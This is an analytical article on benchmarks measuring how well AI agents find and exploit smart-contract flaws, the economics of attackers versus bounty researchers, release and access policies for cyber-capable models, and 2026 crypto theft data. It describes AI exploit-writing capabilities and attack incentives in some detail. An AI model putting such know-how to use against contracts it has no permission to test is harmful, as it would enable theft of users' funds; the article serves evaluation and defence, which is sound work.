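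Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of memorisation, and their results are mixed. The only audit in which none of their 26 setups found a flaw was the October 2025 audit of Sequence, a wallet system. Claude Opus 4.6 even labelled the faulty part secure. This failure is consistent with contamination because the audit is recent, but the two flaws in Sequence were also unusually intricate. The setups did almost as badly on three audits from 2024, finding about 4% of the flaws on average, although reports on those had been available for much longer.

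The new thefts are a further test, because no model could have read about them. Peng and colleagues ran eight setups on both collections, and seven found a larger share of the flaws in the new thefts than in the audits, often about twice as large. The comparison isn't clean, because each theft involved one flaw that somebody had already exploited, while an audit can contain several obscure ones. Still, memorisation can't have been the main reason models could find flaws at all.

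OpenZeppelin also questioned whether some of the flaws were real. Its researchers looked only at the audits from after August 2025, where memorisation was least likely, and rejected four findings labelled high-severity in EVMbench. According to one, an attacker could drain deposits by making a subtraction roll over below zero, but the contract uses a version of Solidity that prevents this automatically. According to another, a trader could cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the order's owner, so the second fails.

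If OpenZeppelin is right, a model that correctly judges this code to be safe loses points. Four flaws out of 120 can change a score by only about three percentage points, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores but not to change the overall results. The errors would also make contamination harder to avoid, because all four disputed flaws come from the Tempo reviews, which are among the few recent ones in the set. OpenAI has not said whether the three flaws it dropped were among these four. OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest in the dispute, since it sells audits and is developing its own AI security tools, but anyone who knows Solidity can check its reasoning against the code.

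### The same tasks with different scores

Chaoyuan Peng did the research as an intern at BlockSec, a security firm co-founded by Yajin Zhou, one of Peng's two co-authors. Their conclusion that audits still need human experts suits the firm's commercial interests. OpenAI and Paradigm have commercial interests too, since OpenAI sells the models and Paradigm launched an AI auditing agent alongside the benchmark. Both teams published their tasks and software, so others can repeat the tests.

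The second objection is that EVMbench doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and runs it in a loop. EVMbench tested 14 setups and mostly paired each model with its own developer's scaffold, such as Claude with Claude Code, so a high score could be due to either the model or the scaffold. Peng and colleagues tested 26 setups on the same 120 flaws, varying the scaffold and how much reasoning each model did.

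They compared an open-source scaffold with the developers' own in six cases. The open-source scaffold found two to six more flaws in five cases and two fewer in the sixth. But four of the six comparisons used the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and each setup ran only once. Changing only the reasoning setting moved that model's score by up to seven flaws within a single scaffold, and more reasoning didn't consistently help. The scaffold probably makes some difference, but these runs can't distinguish a small effect from chance.

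The same problem affects their third objection, that the rankings are unstable. Some ranks did change sharply. Gemini 3 Pro came last at finding flaws and tied for fourth at exploiting them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools fell from second place on the audits to last on the new thefts. Other examples are weaker. Peng and colleagues say that the open-weight model GLM-5 rose from 25th to 7th, but only eight setups took the second test, so it was second from last both times. They also suggest that extra reasoning made GPT-5.2 worse at exploiting flaws, but the differences look more like noise. It scored 37.5% on the lowest reasoning setting, and its worst score, 16.7%, came on the next lowest.

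The paper gives less attention to its most important disagreement with EVMbench, which is over how well models exploit flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.5% at finding flaws, close to the original 45.6%. But GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 41.4% to 49.7% at exploiting them, depending on the reasoning setting, compared with 72.2% in the original. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest exploit score, 61.1%. The tasks, grading and type of scaffold were the same, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell well short of its original score at all four reasoning settings, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

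Peng and colleagues list some possible causes among their study's limitations. They reached every model through OpenRouter, an intermediary, and cite research showing that some such services supply a different model from the one they advertise. Some runs may also have hit a time limit. If something in their setup hurt GPT-5.3-Codex's performance on EVMbench's exploit tasks, it could also have hurt agents' performance on the new thefts.

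### No exploits in 110 attempts

For the new thefts, Peng and colleagues collected 22 attacks that took place after mid-February 2026. Each exploited a single flaw in a contract whose code was available and caused a financial loss. The team ran its experiments between 28 February and 8 March, so the attacks were at most a few weeks old.

Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases the team could grade for it (65%). GPT-5.3-Codex found it in 13 of 22. All or nearly all of the eight setups found the flaw in six cases, and none found it in four others.

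Five agents then tried to exploit each contract on a forked chain, starting from the moment before the real attack. They had six hours per contract and no hints, and succeeded if they finished with a profit. None of the 110 attempts succeeded. According to Peng and colleagues, the agents spent most of their time reading code without settling on a plan, gave up after failed transactions, or could not combine all the steps an attack needed.

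Zhou's public argument centred on the result of zero exploits. "AI auditing has real value, but replacing humans is not close," he wrote, as quoted in The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026). Zero exploits would not by itself show that models are bad at auditing, since an auditor can report a flaw without stealing anything. The scores for finding flaws are more relevant, and they already show that the best agent missed about a third of the flaws in the new thefts and more than half of those in the audits.

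The zero is more surprising for the six easy cases. Their flaws were mostly confined to a single function and nearly every agent could find them, yet no agent made a profit from any of them. When every attempt fails, it is hard to tell whether the tasks were too difficult or the test was faulty. The usual check is to confirm that a known solution passes the grader, which EVMbench's answer keys make possible. Peng and colleagues chose only attacks that could be reproduced in isolation, but they do not report this check.

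### Why SCONE-bench found 19 and this test found none

On SCONE-bench, three models had together exploited the contracts in 19 of 34 thefts that took place after March 2025. Both studies used forked chains, required a profit and tried to exclude attacks that the models could have read about. If the two sets of thefts had been equally hard and the tests equivalent, chance would produce a gap this large only a few times in a million.

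| | SCONE-bench | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the thefts | DeFiHackLabs | ClaraHacks and BlockSec's archive |
| Models | 3 | 5 |
| Attempts by each model at each theft | 8 | 1 |
| Time limit | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Money at the start | A million units of the chain's currency | The agent has to prepare the tokens it needs |
| Profit required | At least 0.1 units | Any net profit |
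| Thefts exploited by at least one model | 19 of 34 | 0 of 22 |

The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, because Peng and colleagues used newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6. Their test also allowed more time and required less profit.

The number of attempts must explain some of the difference. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts on SCONE-bench when it had eight tries at each. It needed at least one success on each of those 13, so it succeeded in at least 13 of 160 tries, or 8%. At that rate, 110 single attempts would produce about nine successes. Giving each agent only one attempt could therefore lower the score a great deal, but probably not to zero.

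The remaining possible explanations are differences in the thefts and the starting money, and faults in the test. SCONE-bench's archive may favour simpler attacks. Its agents also had no need to borrow, whereas Peng and colleagues list flash loans among the steps their agents failed to combine. The need to borrow could explain many failures on complicated contracts. It explains failures on easy ones less well, although the paper doesn't say how much money each attack would have required.

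The CyberChainBench scores also suggest that these models' true ability was well above zero. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged more than a third of the thief's profit when told where the flaw was, and the slightly newer Opus 4.7 averaged about a fifth on recent attacks without being told. Peng and colleagues' agents were not told either, but they mostly found the flaw themselves in the six easy cases.

No one has changed the differences one at a time, so the published data can't show how much each contributed. The most useful experiment would be to run the same models on the 22 thefts under SCONE-bench's conditions, and on the 34 under Peng and colleagues' conditions. This should now be possible, because BlockSec has released its data and scripts, and Anthropic released SCONE-bench's dataset and software in May 2026. An easier first step would be to replay the 22 real attacks through the second team's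 grader.

OpenAI and Paradigm do not seem to have answered the criticism publicly. The Block reported the dispute on 20 March without a response from either, and OpenAI's revised page does not mention the criticism.

### Scores for newer models

Newer models have since replaced all those in the dispute, but few published scores show how much difference this makes. The latest EVMbench scores appear to be OpenAI's revised figures and the March results from Peng and colleagues. The latest SCONE-bench scores appear to be from the May 2026 update, in which Claude Mythos Preview exploited every contract.

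The May results are directly relevant to the zero, because Cheng and colleagues used only thefts reported after the models' training cutoffs. Older Claude models also took money from some of the contracts, though Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one besides Mythos Preview to exploit a contract called Truebit, and no other model exploited Makina, another contract. Models available in early 2026 could therefore carry out at least some thefts they had never read about. Each model again had eight attempts, and the cases came from the same archive as before, so the result doesn't settle how the models would have done on BlockSec's 22.

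Anthropic's later safety reports concentrate on other kinds of software. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, lists tests on web browsers and widely used open-source programs, but none on smart contracts. It describes the model as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks such as writing exploits. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic highlights four tests, none of which is a smart contract benchmark.

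Mythos Preview's perfect success rate on the updated SCONE-bench set leaves little room to measure newer models. The 22 thefts that every agent failed on in March would leave more room, but there seem to be no published scores on them for any later model.

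## Who gains: costs, bounties and decisions about release

A thief can often steal money with the same code an auditor uses to demonstrate a flaw. Gervais and Zhou, who built A1, calculated that if both sides had the same tools, thieves could profit from flaws worth a tenth of what honest researchers would need to make a profit. The gap comes from the size of bug bounties and applies only to outsiders who search other people's contracts. Owners who check their own contracts before launch are in a better position than the thief. The hardest cases are running contracts whose owners nobody can reach, because researchers have no one to warn or collect a bounty from.

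### One exploit, two uses

Andersson and colleagues expect that attaching a demonstration written by PoCo to a report will improve an auditor's chance of a larger reward. A thief could try to adapt the same code to attack the live contract.

Demonstrations differ in how close they are to theft. A PoCo test may show only that a pause switch doesn't work, and ReX counted an exploit that created tokens without selling them. A1's output comes closest, because A1 accepts only attacks that make money. The Register's *At last, a use case for AI agents with sky-high ROI* (2025) quotes Zhou calling the system "really close to a human hacker".

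An audit and a theft differ mostly in things outside the code. An auditor has the owner's permission, through a commission or the published terms of a bounty, and works on a private copy of the chain, where a successful attack moves nobody's money. The auditor tells the owner about the flaw before anyone else and receives a fee or a bounty, while a thief takes whatever the contract held. A language model can't verify most of this from a request for an exploit, which is one reason AI companies have begun to check who is asking.

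### The tenfold gap

Gervais and Zhou imagine an attacker and a researcher who both scan contracts with A1. Each scan costs $3, one contract in 1,000 has an exploitable flaw, and each side has an even chance of finding it first. Finding one flaw takes 1,000 scans on average, or $3,000. Each side is first only half the time, so it spends $6,000 for every flaw it finds first. The attacker breaks even if the average flaw is worth $6,000, but a researcher who receives a 10% bounty needs it to be worth $60,000.

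Let *c* be the cost of a scan, *ρ* the share of contracts with a flaw, *V* the value of the exploit and *b* the bounty as a share of that value. The attacker's expected profit per scan is *ρV*/2 − *c*, and the researcher's is *ρbV*/2 − *c*. The attacker breaks even when *V* is 2*c*/*ρ* and the researcher when *V* is 2*c*/(*bρ*), so the researcher always needs a flaw worth 1/*b* times as much. Raising the bounty from 10% to 50% would reduce that multiple from ten to two.

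| | Break-even value if 1 contract in 1,000 has a flaw | If 1 in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Researcher with a 50% bounty | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| Researcher with a 10% bounty | $60,000 | $600,000 |

Gervais and Zhou conclude that researchers would do as well as attackers only if bounties approached the full value of the exploit or the cost of defensive scanning fell tenfold. The second change would close the gap only if attackers' costs stayed the same. If a scan cost 30 cents for everyone, the researcher would break even at $6,000 and the attacker at $600. Costs have been falling for everyone. Xiao and colleagues found in the SCONE-bench study that the number of tokens Claude models needed for a successful exploit fell by about two-thirds in just under six months.

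The gap could also widen, because attackers and defenders can each spend what they earn on more scans. A $100,000 theft would pay for about 33,000 scans, while a $10,000 bounty for the same flaw would pay for about 3,300. This difference matters most for researchers who depend on bounties for income. A security firm with paying clients or investors can keep scanning without a recent bounty.

The dollar figures are less reliable than the ratio. Gervais and Zhou describe $3 as the 95th percentile of o3-pro's costs, but their average o3-pro run cost $3.59, so $3 is almost certainly too low. The calculation also assumes that at least one side always succeeds, whereas o3-pro succeeded in 54% of its runs. With $3.59 and 54% instead, and if the two sides' failures are independent, the attacker would break even at about $9,100 and the researcher at about $91,000.

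In the SCONE-bench study's scan of 2,849 contracts, GPT-5 found two flaws worth $3,694 and cost $3,476 to run. With a 10% bounty, an honest researcher would have earned $369 and lost more than $3,100. Even a 50% bounty would have covered only a little over half the cost. But a thief who lost half the value to a rival would also have lost money, so these results don't show that attackers can easily make a living this way.

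A scan is also worth less the later it starts. In a separate calculation, Gervais and Zhou estimated that o3-pro had a 46.5% chance of producing an exploit before the real attack if it started as soon as the flaw appeared, and a 21% chance if it started a week later. They capped the average takings at $20,000, so if one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, a scan that starts a week late is worth at most $4.20. It would cost at least $6, including the $3 of overhead that this calculation adds to the cost of running the model.

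Zhou nevertheless told The Register that o3-pro would stay profitable at one flaw in 1,000 as long as the flaw was less than 30 days old. The same claim appears in the paper's main text, but a figure caption gives six flaws in 1,000 as the rate needed for profitability at 30 days, which fits the arithmetic better.

### Owners can do better than thieves

The "defender" in Gervais and Zhou's calculation is an outside researcher whose income comes from bounties. Zhou told The Register that project teams could lose everything in the contract, while outsiders' rewards are often capped at 10%. He recommended that teams run tools like A1 on their own contracts continuously, since relying on outsiders means trusting them to report flaws for the bounty instead of exploiting them.

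An owner who scans before deployment doesn't have to race anyone. Assuming again a $3 scan and one flaw in 1,000, the scan is worth its cost if the contract will hold more than $3,000, half the attacker's break-even value. If the scan finds only 54% of flaws, the figure rises to about $5,500, still below the attacker's $6,000. A 50% bounty on a $100,000 flaw would cost the owner $50,000, so spending a few dollars to look for it first makes sense. Xiao and colleagues built SCONE-bench so that developers can also use its agent to audit contracts before launch.

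Widespread scanning by owners would hurt attackers even if it missed many flaws. If owners found and fixed half of them, an attacker would need twice as many scans to find one, and an exploit would have to yield $12,000 instead of $6,000 for the attacker to break even.

These figures leave out labor costs. Gervais and Zhou acknowledge that they did not count the human work of sorting through findings, and somebody also has to repair the code. Labor costs should be modest for a tool that reports only working exploits, because it needs a person only when it finds one, but they could be much larger for a tool that raises many false alarms.

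A single scan is also not enough, because the code may stay on the chain for years and an attacker can return with a better model. Scanning again after launch could still find a flaw before an attacker uses it. Gervais and Zhou could date the flaw's appearance in about half of their 36 incidents, and in half of those, more than 24 days passed before the attack. An owner who found the flaw in that time could replace the code behind a proxy or trigger an emergency stop, if the contract had either. Otherwise the owner might only be able to ask users to withdraw their money, which could also alert thieves.

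Zhou's argument depends on owners caring about all the money in a contract. Much of that money usually belongs to users, and a pseudonymous developer may lose little by walking away after a theft. So the projects that would gain the most from scanning are not always the most likely to do it.

The calculation also leaves out attackers' legal risk. The Register cites an estimate that authorities act on only 0.05% of cybercrime and concludes that the risk makes little difference. Suppose a thief would pay $1 million to avoid prison. A 0.05% chance of prison would then add $500 to the cost of each theft, raising the break-even value from $6,000 to $6,500. The real risk could be higher for large thefts, which attract more investigators. Many people also wouldn't steal even if they were certain to get away with it. Zhou says he usually models everyone as financially rational, which is a sensible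 precaution when designing defences but probably overstates the number of thieves.

### When there is nobody to warn

Security researchers usually report a software flaw privately and wait for a fix before publishing the details. The two flaws that the SCONE-bench models found show how this can fail for smart contracts.

The first was the reward calculator that mistakenly credited its users with tokens. Xiao and colleagues wrote to the developers using contact information in the source code but got no reply. They then began planning a rescue with SEAL, a group of volunteer security experts, but meanwhile an anonymous white-hat (a hacker who means to help) independently took all the money at risk and returned it to its owners.

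The second flaw let anyone claim the trading fees of tokens whose creators had not named a recipient. The researchers found no way to contact the developer. Four days after the model found the flaw, an attacker who had independently discovered it stole about $1,000.

Both sums were small, but the same thing could happen with a much larger one. A researcher who can't reach the owner can keep quiet and hope that nobody else finds the flaw. A public warning may let some users withdraw their money, but it also helps thieves find the flaw. The researcher can also rescue the money by exploiting the live contract without permission. Until the money is returned, this looks the same as a theft to anyone watching the chain, and users have to trust a stranger with their money.

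Bounties don't help in these cases either. If nobody is responsible for the contract, the researcher earns nothing and can't recover the cost of finding a flaw, but a thief can still take just as much. Better tools for finding flaws will therefore leave honest finders with no good option more often. Some research projects' plans seem to overlook this. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), which presents an auditing system called Heimdallr, promises to report new flaws privately and ensure that the affected teams fix them before details become public. This works only if a team can be reached and can change the code.

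### What researchers release

In the first draft of the A1 paper, from 8 July 2025, Gervais and Zhou promised to publish the code. Within days, they had removed the promise. Zhou told The Register that they were "not yet sure whether it's the right move", given how powerful the system was. They still published a description of how the system works, which was enough for the *V2E* team to build a copy that solved nearly as many incidents. Withholding the code therefore mainly stops people who lack the skill or patience to rebuild it.

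ReX's developers intend to be more open. They have published a dataset and say they will release their code and prompts once their paper is accepted. They note that their exploits concern incidents that were already public, but they also worry that novices could use language models to launch real attacks. A complete system would make such attacks easier than a dataset would.

Andersson and colleagues published PoCo's results and its collection of flaws, demonstrations and patches, but they share the prototype only on request because people could use it to hack real contracts. *EvoPoC* (2026) describes a system that both finds and exploits flaws. Its developers say they intend to release the full version only to vetted researchers and auditors, for use on contracts they have permission to test.

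A vetted user can still copy the software or ignore the rules after receiving it. Heimdallr avoids part of this problem by keeping its exploit generator on its own servers and offering it as an online service to vetted developers and audit firms, who can be cut off if they misuse it. These customers have to trust the service with code that may not be public yet.

Secrecy also makes research harder to check. *SmartPoC* notes that A1, PoCo and ReX had no runnable public versions, so its developers compared their system with simplified versions they wrote themselves. A competitor's version is a poor substitute for the original, which is one reason success rates in this field are hard to compare.

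Anthropic, by contrast, published the SCONE-bench dataset and announced that the full software for running the tests would follow. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use the benchmark but argue that attackers "already have strong financial incentives to build these tools independently". On this view, withholding the tools would mostly deprive defenders, who need them to test and fix their contracts before they are attacked.

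This is a good argument for releasing the data, because working exploits for SCONE-bench's cases were already public and a thief learns little from seeing the cases again. It is also fairly convincing when applied to skilled, well-funded attackers, who could assemble the software themselves. It is weaker when applied to people who would never build such a system but might download and run one, which is the group that worries ReX's developers.

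Even if attackers will eventually build the same tool, delaying its release by several months gives developers time to check new contracts and move money out of old ones. A release also doesn't help both sides equally if the owners of many vulnerable contracts are absent or unable to change the code, because thieves can use the tool on those contracts while there may be no one to defend them.

Huang and colleagues study ways to make published source code harder for attackers' models to scan. They chose to end their tests once a model had fully identified the cause of a flaw, without measuring whether it could finish an attack, because adding exploit writing and feedback would have turned their test software into a reusable system for developing exploits. Their study therefore provides less evidence of how many thefts their defence would prevent.

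Anthropic restricts its models much more tightly than its benchmark, and doesn't apply the same reasoning to them. The two policies are consistent because restricting access to a model is more likely to hinder attackers. A competent programmer can build the software around a model, but training a leading model takes far more money and expertise.

### Who may use the strongest models

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had separate rules for cybersecurity work, including work on ordinary software. According to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic blocks most such work on its generally available models, because the skills needed to fix a flaw also help to exploit it. Ordinary users can still look for flaws in their own source code, but the safeguards may interrupt them if they try to confirm that a flaw is exploitable. Professionals can apply for fewer restrictions.

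Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three levels of access: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Anthropic checks who applicants are, what work they do and how well they protect their accounts. It reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government. Individuals, including bug bounty hunters, can get only the lowest level.

This could add to the disadvantage that independent researchers already had in Gervais and Zhou's calculation. Audit firms, which mostly review customers' code, also face an extra step. Approval covers only an organisation's own code and systems, so a firm has to apply separately to use the model on a customer's code.

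Anthropic also tries to give defenders the model's results without giving them direct access to it. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert. This suits a developer preparing a contract for launch, but it is less useful to an auditor who needs a working demonstration to convince a client, or to the owner of a contract that cannot be patched.

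According to the same announcement, Anthropic gave some organisations access to the strongest models months before others so that defenders of critical software could find and fix flaws before attackers had models of similar ability. It also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Such subsidies lower costs for defenders alone, and by Gervais and Zhou's calculation, the gap can close only if that happens.

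OpenAI's programme is similar. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass an identity check that includes government ID. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, which makes an approved account harder to take over. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November the company offered its newest cybersecurity model first to a limited number of customers who use it to test defences by attacking them, with extra identity checks and monitoring.

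Identity checks can't stop people who use models without them. DeepSeek R1, which anyone can download and run, solved 10 of A1's 36 incidents in 2025. The restrictions therefore help most while the best restricted models are clearly better than the best unrestricted ones.

The monitoring has also caused conflict with the defenders it is meant to serve. OpenAI runs a programme for finding and fixing flaws. Johnson reports that the company told members it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing it. Some feared that OpenAI would use their work to train competing products. The company's safety lead, Fouad Matin, later said that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. Anthropic also keeps customers' data by default to look for misuse, and it plans to let eligible organisations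 store the data on systems they control. Data from a smart contract auditor could include flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so a leak could show thieves which contracts to rob.

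## 2026: reported attacks and the defensive response

AI companies restrict their strongest models partly to keep thieves from using them. Security firms say that thieves already use language models to attack smart contracts, and infer this from which contracts thieves attack and how quickly. The firms are probably right, but there seems to be no public proof that a model found or wrote the exploit in any particular theft. Thieves exploited more contract flaws in early 2026 than in early 2025, but they still stole most of the money through compromised computers, keys and people. Several defences could have stopped past thefts, though there is little evidence of how well they stop new ones.

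### How security firms infer the use of AI

There is direct evidence of AI use in a different crime, a series of attacks on South Korean banks. According to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), the security firm CrowdStrike found files that the attacker had left on open servers. They included session histories from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and settings for ARTEX, a Chinese system that tests defences by attacking them. Even with these files, it would be easy to blame the wrong model, because ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model and some of the Claude Code sessions used models from other companies.

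There is no such evidence for any of the crypto thefts that people have blamed on AI. In the first half of 2026, Truebit, which handles costly computations for other crypto projects, lost 8,535 ether, worth $26.44 million according to security companies cited by The Record. The thief exploited an arithmetic overflow in a contract more than five years old. In DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars*, Gabi Urrutia of the security firm Halborn calls the theft a likely case of AI use, because models make it cheap to search old code, but according to the article nobody has confirmed this.

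A person could also have found the flaw. Overflows are among the best-known mistakes in smart contracts, as DL News notes in another article. Only two of the models in Anthropic's May 2026 tests were capable of the exploit, though a thief could still have used a weaker model for help.

Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, identified $36.7 million stolen from projects with no published source code. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* says Chainalysis found five such projects. An attacker without the source has to work from bytecode, and a Chainalysis executive told Cointelegraph that attackers use language models to do this at scale (*Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now*, 2026). Models probably help, but attackers also have other methods. teEther wrote exploits from bytecode alone in 2018, and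 ordinary decompilers, which turn bytecode back into something like source code, have become easier to use. An insider could also have known about a flaw without reading any bytecode.

In June 2026, Mitchell Amador, the chief executive of the bug bounty company Immunefi, blamed new models for a rise in attacks, and a Cointelegraph headline quoted him on a "vulnerability apocalypse". Five months earlier, in CoinDesk's *Crypto's worst year for hacks wasn't a smart contract issue* (2026), he had said that on-chain security was improving even as losses rose. The article attributed most of 2025's losses to failures such as stolen passwords. Both of his statements could be true if better models changed the situation in between. But honest researchers have the same models, and Immunefi can see how many flaws researchers report much more easily than which tools thieves use.

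Other attributions to AI rest on even weaker evidence. The OECD's incident monitor labels a $4.7 million theft from Secret Network as AI-assisted. The entry, *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026), bases this on a news article that mentioned models' growing ability to analyse old code. The summary is machine-generated, and the OECD warns that the monitor's contents are not its official view. After hackers withdrew about $320 million from Liquid Network, a system built on Bitcoin, the technology chief of the wallet maker Ledger suggested that they might be well-meaning people who had "intensively played with recent LLMs". The remark, quoted in osumiakari.jp's *ビットコインのサイドチェーン「Liquid Network」から約4000BTCが流出、自称ホワイトハッカーによるものか* (2026), was made on the day of the withdrawal, before anyone had established the cause.

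The best evidence that thieves use AI comes from the age of the contracts they attack. Natalie Newson of CertiK, a firm that audits contracts, told Cointelegraph that AI use is hard to prove, so she looks for changes in attackers' behaviour. CertiK counted 73 thefts in the first half of 2026 that exploited code at least a year old, compared with 45 in the whole of 2025, so the rate roughly tripled. If AI reduced the work of searching for flaws, it would produce this pattern, because there are many old contracts and few hold enough money to justify weeks of human work. But the number of old contracts also grows every year, and one successful theft can lead people to look for copies of the same code, which takes only a simple script.

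Stephen Ajayi of the security firm Hacken told DL News that his firm sees identical attacks on many contracts at once, with attackers probing thousands in minutes. This is good evidence of automation, but not specifically of language models, since fuzzers can also search contracts in bulk.

Nearly all of these people work for companies that sell audits, scanning, tracing or bounties and benefit from fear of AI. They may still be right, and several, including Ajayi and Newson, are careful not to claim more than they can prove. The sceptics have interests too. Haseeb Qureshi, who called fears of a "hackpocalypse" a "false alarm", is managing partner of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly.

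Model providers keep records of how customers use their systems, and these could show whether a language model was used in some of the thefts. But a thief who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with a provider.

### Losses from 2024 to 2026

The table shows quarterly totals of the monthly losses and incidents in CertiK's *Security Dashboard* (2026), with the number of incidents in brackets. The totals cover all kinds of crypto theft and fraud, and the losses exclude money that companies froze or thieves returned.

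| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $519 million (212) | $1.80 billion (250) | $601 million (186) |
| April to June | $799 million (171) | $921 million (177) | $724 million (223) |
| July to September | $869 million (198) | $582 million (180) | $879 million (255) |
| October to December | $903 million (255) | $553 million (192) | $3.93 billion (144), to 21 November |

The largest losses were at two exchanges. Bybit lost about $1.4 billion in February 2025, after attackers compromised a supplier of its wallet software (CertiK, 2025), and Binance lost about $6.3 billion in October 2026. The blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs blames a North Korean state-backed group for both thefts (Deutscher, *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist*, 2026). The Binance thieves used a malicious smart contract to take control of a wallet, but they needed an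 authorisation to run it. Binance found that they had compromised an engineer's laptop and bypassed the company's approval procedures. The security firm PeckShield estimates that the ten largest thefts made up 92% of the $8.6 billion lost in 2026 by the end of October (InternetUA, *Збитки від хакерських атак у жовтні сягнули $6,48 млрд*, 2026).

A single huge theft can't distort the number of incidents in the same way. Incidents rose steadily through the first three quarters of 2026, but only to the level of late 2024. The overall count therefore shows no clear break when models became good at writing exploits.

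The split by cause changed more. The figures for early 2025 are CertiK's, as reported at the time by Batycka in *Crypto lost to hacks and scams in H1 2025 tops 2024 total*, and those for early 2026 are from CertiK (2026). Both sets of figures are gross losses.

| | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised wallets | $1.7 billion in 34 incidents | $445 million in 33 |
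| Phishing | $410 million in 132 | $366 million in 63 |
| Flaws in code | $283 million in 114 | $152 million in 204 |

The number of thefts through code flaws rose by 79%. Better record-keeping may explain some of the increase, because CertiK originally counted 290 incidents of all kinds for early 2025 and now counts 345 for the same period. Even if all 55 added incidents were thefts through code flaws, the number of such thefts would still have risen by about 20%.

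Losses to code flaws fell by almost half between early 2025 and early 2026, but most of the 2025 figure probably came from one theft, in which an attacker took $223 million from the exchange Cetus through an arithmetic overflow. Without that theft, losses would have more than doubled, from about $60 million.

The median loss per incident recorded by CertiK also fell, from $230,784 in the first half of 2024 (*2024 Q2H1 Hack3d Report*, 2024) to $138,703 in the first half of 2026. Qureshi cites this decline as a reason not to worry, but it is weak evidence for his side because the typical theft should also get smaller if models make it worthwhile to rob contracts that hold little money.

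Other firms' counts differ so much that a record in one series means little by itself. Unchained (2026) reports that the security firm Blockaid verified 212 exploits in the first half of 2026, about 3.4 times as many as in all of 2025. That implies about 62 exploits in 2025, while CertiK's dashboard lists 799 incidents for that year. Blockaid uses a narrower definition, and part of its increase may reflect better coverage. Four of the 212 exploits cost roughly twice as much as the rest, which together cost about $358 million.

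The categories are unreliable too. CertiK says that two April thefts, from Kelp DAO and Drift, drove the total for compromised wallets, but the two add up to $576 million, which is more than that total. Its dashboard also lists $6.41 billion of "exploit" losses for October, which must include Binance. A reader who took "exploit" to mean "contract flaw" would wrongly conclude that losses from contract flaws had suddenly multiplied.

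The available totals for 2024 do not separate losses by cause. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) covers 218 large incidents from January 2022 to March 2026. Losses were $1.08 billion in 2024 and $2.36 billion in 2025. Over the whole period, stolen private keys accounted for 24% of losses, and phishing and social engineering for 20%. Access control failures caused 13%, price manipulation 9%, and errors in a contract's business logic 4%. Flaws in code may therefore have caused around half of the losses over this period, compared with 12% in CertiK's figures for early 2026.

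The low share in 2026 largely reflects the thefts from Kelp DAO and Drift. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* reports that Blockaid links both to North Korea. Hacken traced 88% of the money stolen from April to June to compromised keys, signers and infrastructure. Criminals may well use AI to write more convincing messages to the employees they target. Chainalysis found that scams using AI took $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for others, although bigger operations may be more likely to buy AI tools. Using AI to deceive people is different from using it to write exploits, and fixing contracts would not prevent it.

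### More scanning and more frequent audits

Urrutia and Ajayi, like Zhou, want developers to scan their contracts continuously. DL News reports only one success, a modest one. Octane Security's AI tool found a serious bug in Nethermind, which is software for running Ethereum, not a smart contract.

Research results are more encouraging. *DeFiScreener* (2026) describes a tool that compares contracts with past attacks to decide which contracts deserve closer inspection. It detected 98.6% of 207 past attacks, which had cost about $2.97 billion, and 84% of its warnings were correct. It also detected 14 of 17 attacks (82%) that the researchers treated as new. The second test is closer to what a developer needs, but 17 attacks is a small sample. As with Slither, the share of correct warnings would probably be much lower on ordinary contracts, and someone would have to check the false alarms.

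Repeated audits could help with old code, but only if they cover the part that thieves attack. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) covers 135 incidents from the first half of 2026 and identifies published audits for 68 of the affected projects. In 46 of those 68 cases, the attackers used something the auditors had not been asked to examine, such as a signing key, a website or a later version of the code. These cases accounted for 94% of the money lost by the 68 projects, or 72% without the two largest thefts.

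In 20 cases, the attack went through something an auditor had reviewed. The most relevant review was typically 18 months old, which gives some support to auditing again with newer tools, but three of the projects had been audited less than six months before the theft. The dataset leaves out audited projects that nobody robbed, so it can't show how much audits reduce the risk. Two of its three authors work for ack3, which sells reviews that include AI scans beyond the code a client asks it to examine. The company therefore benefits from the conclusion that narrow audits miss too much.

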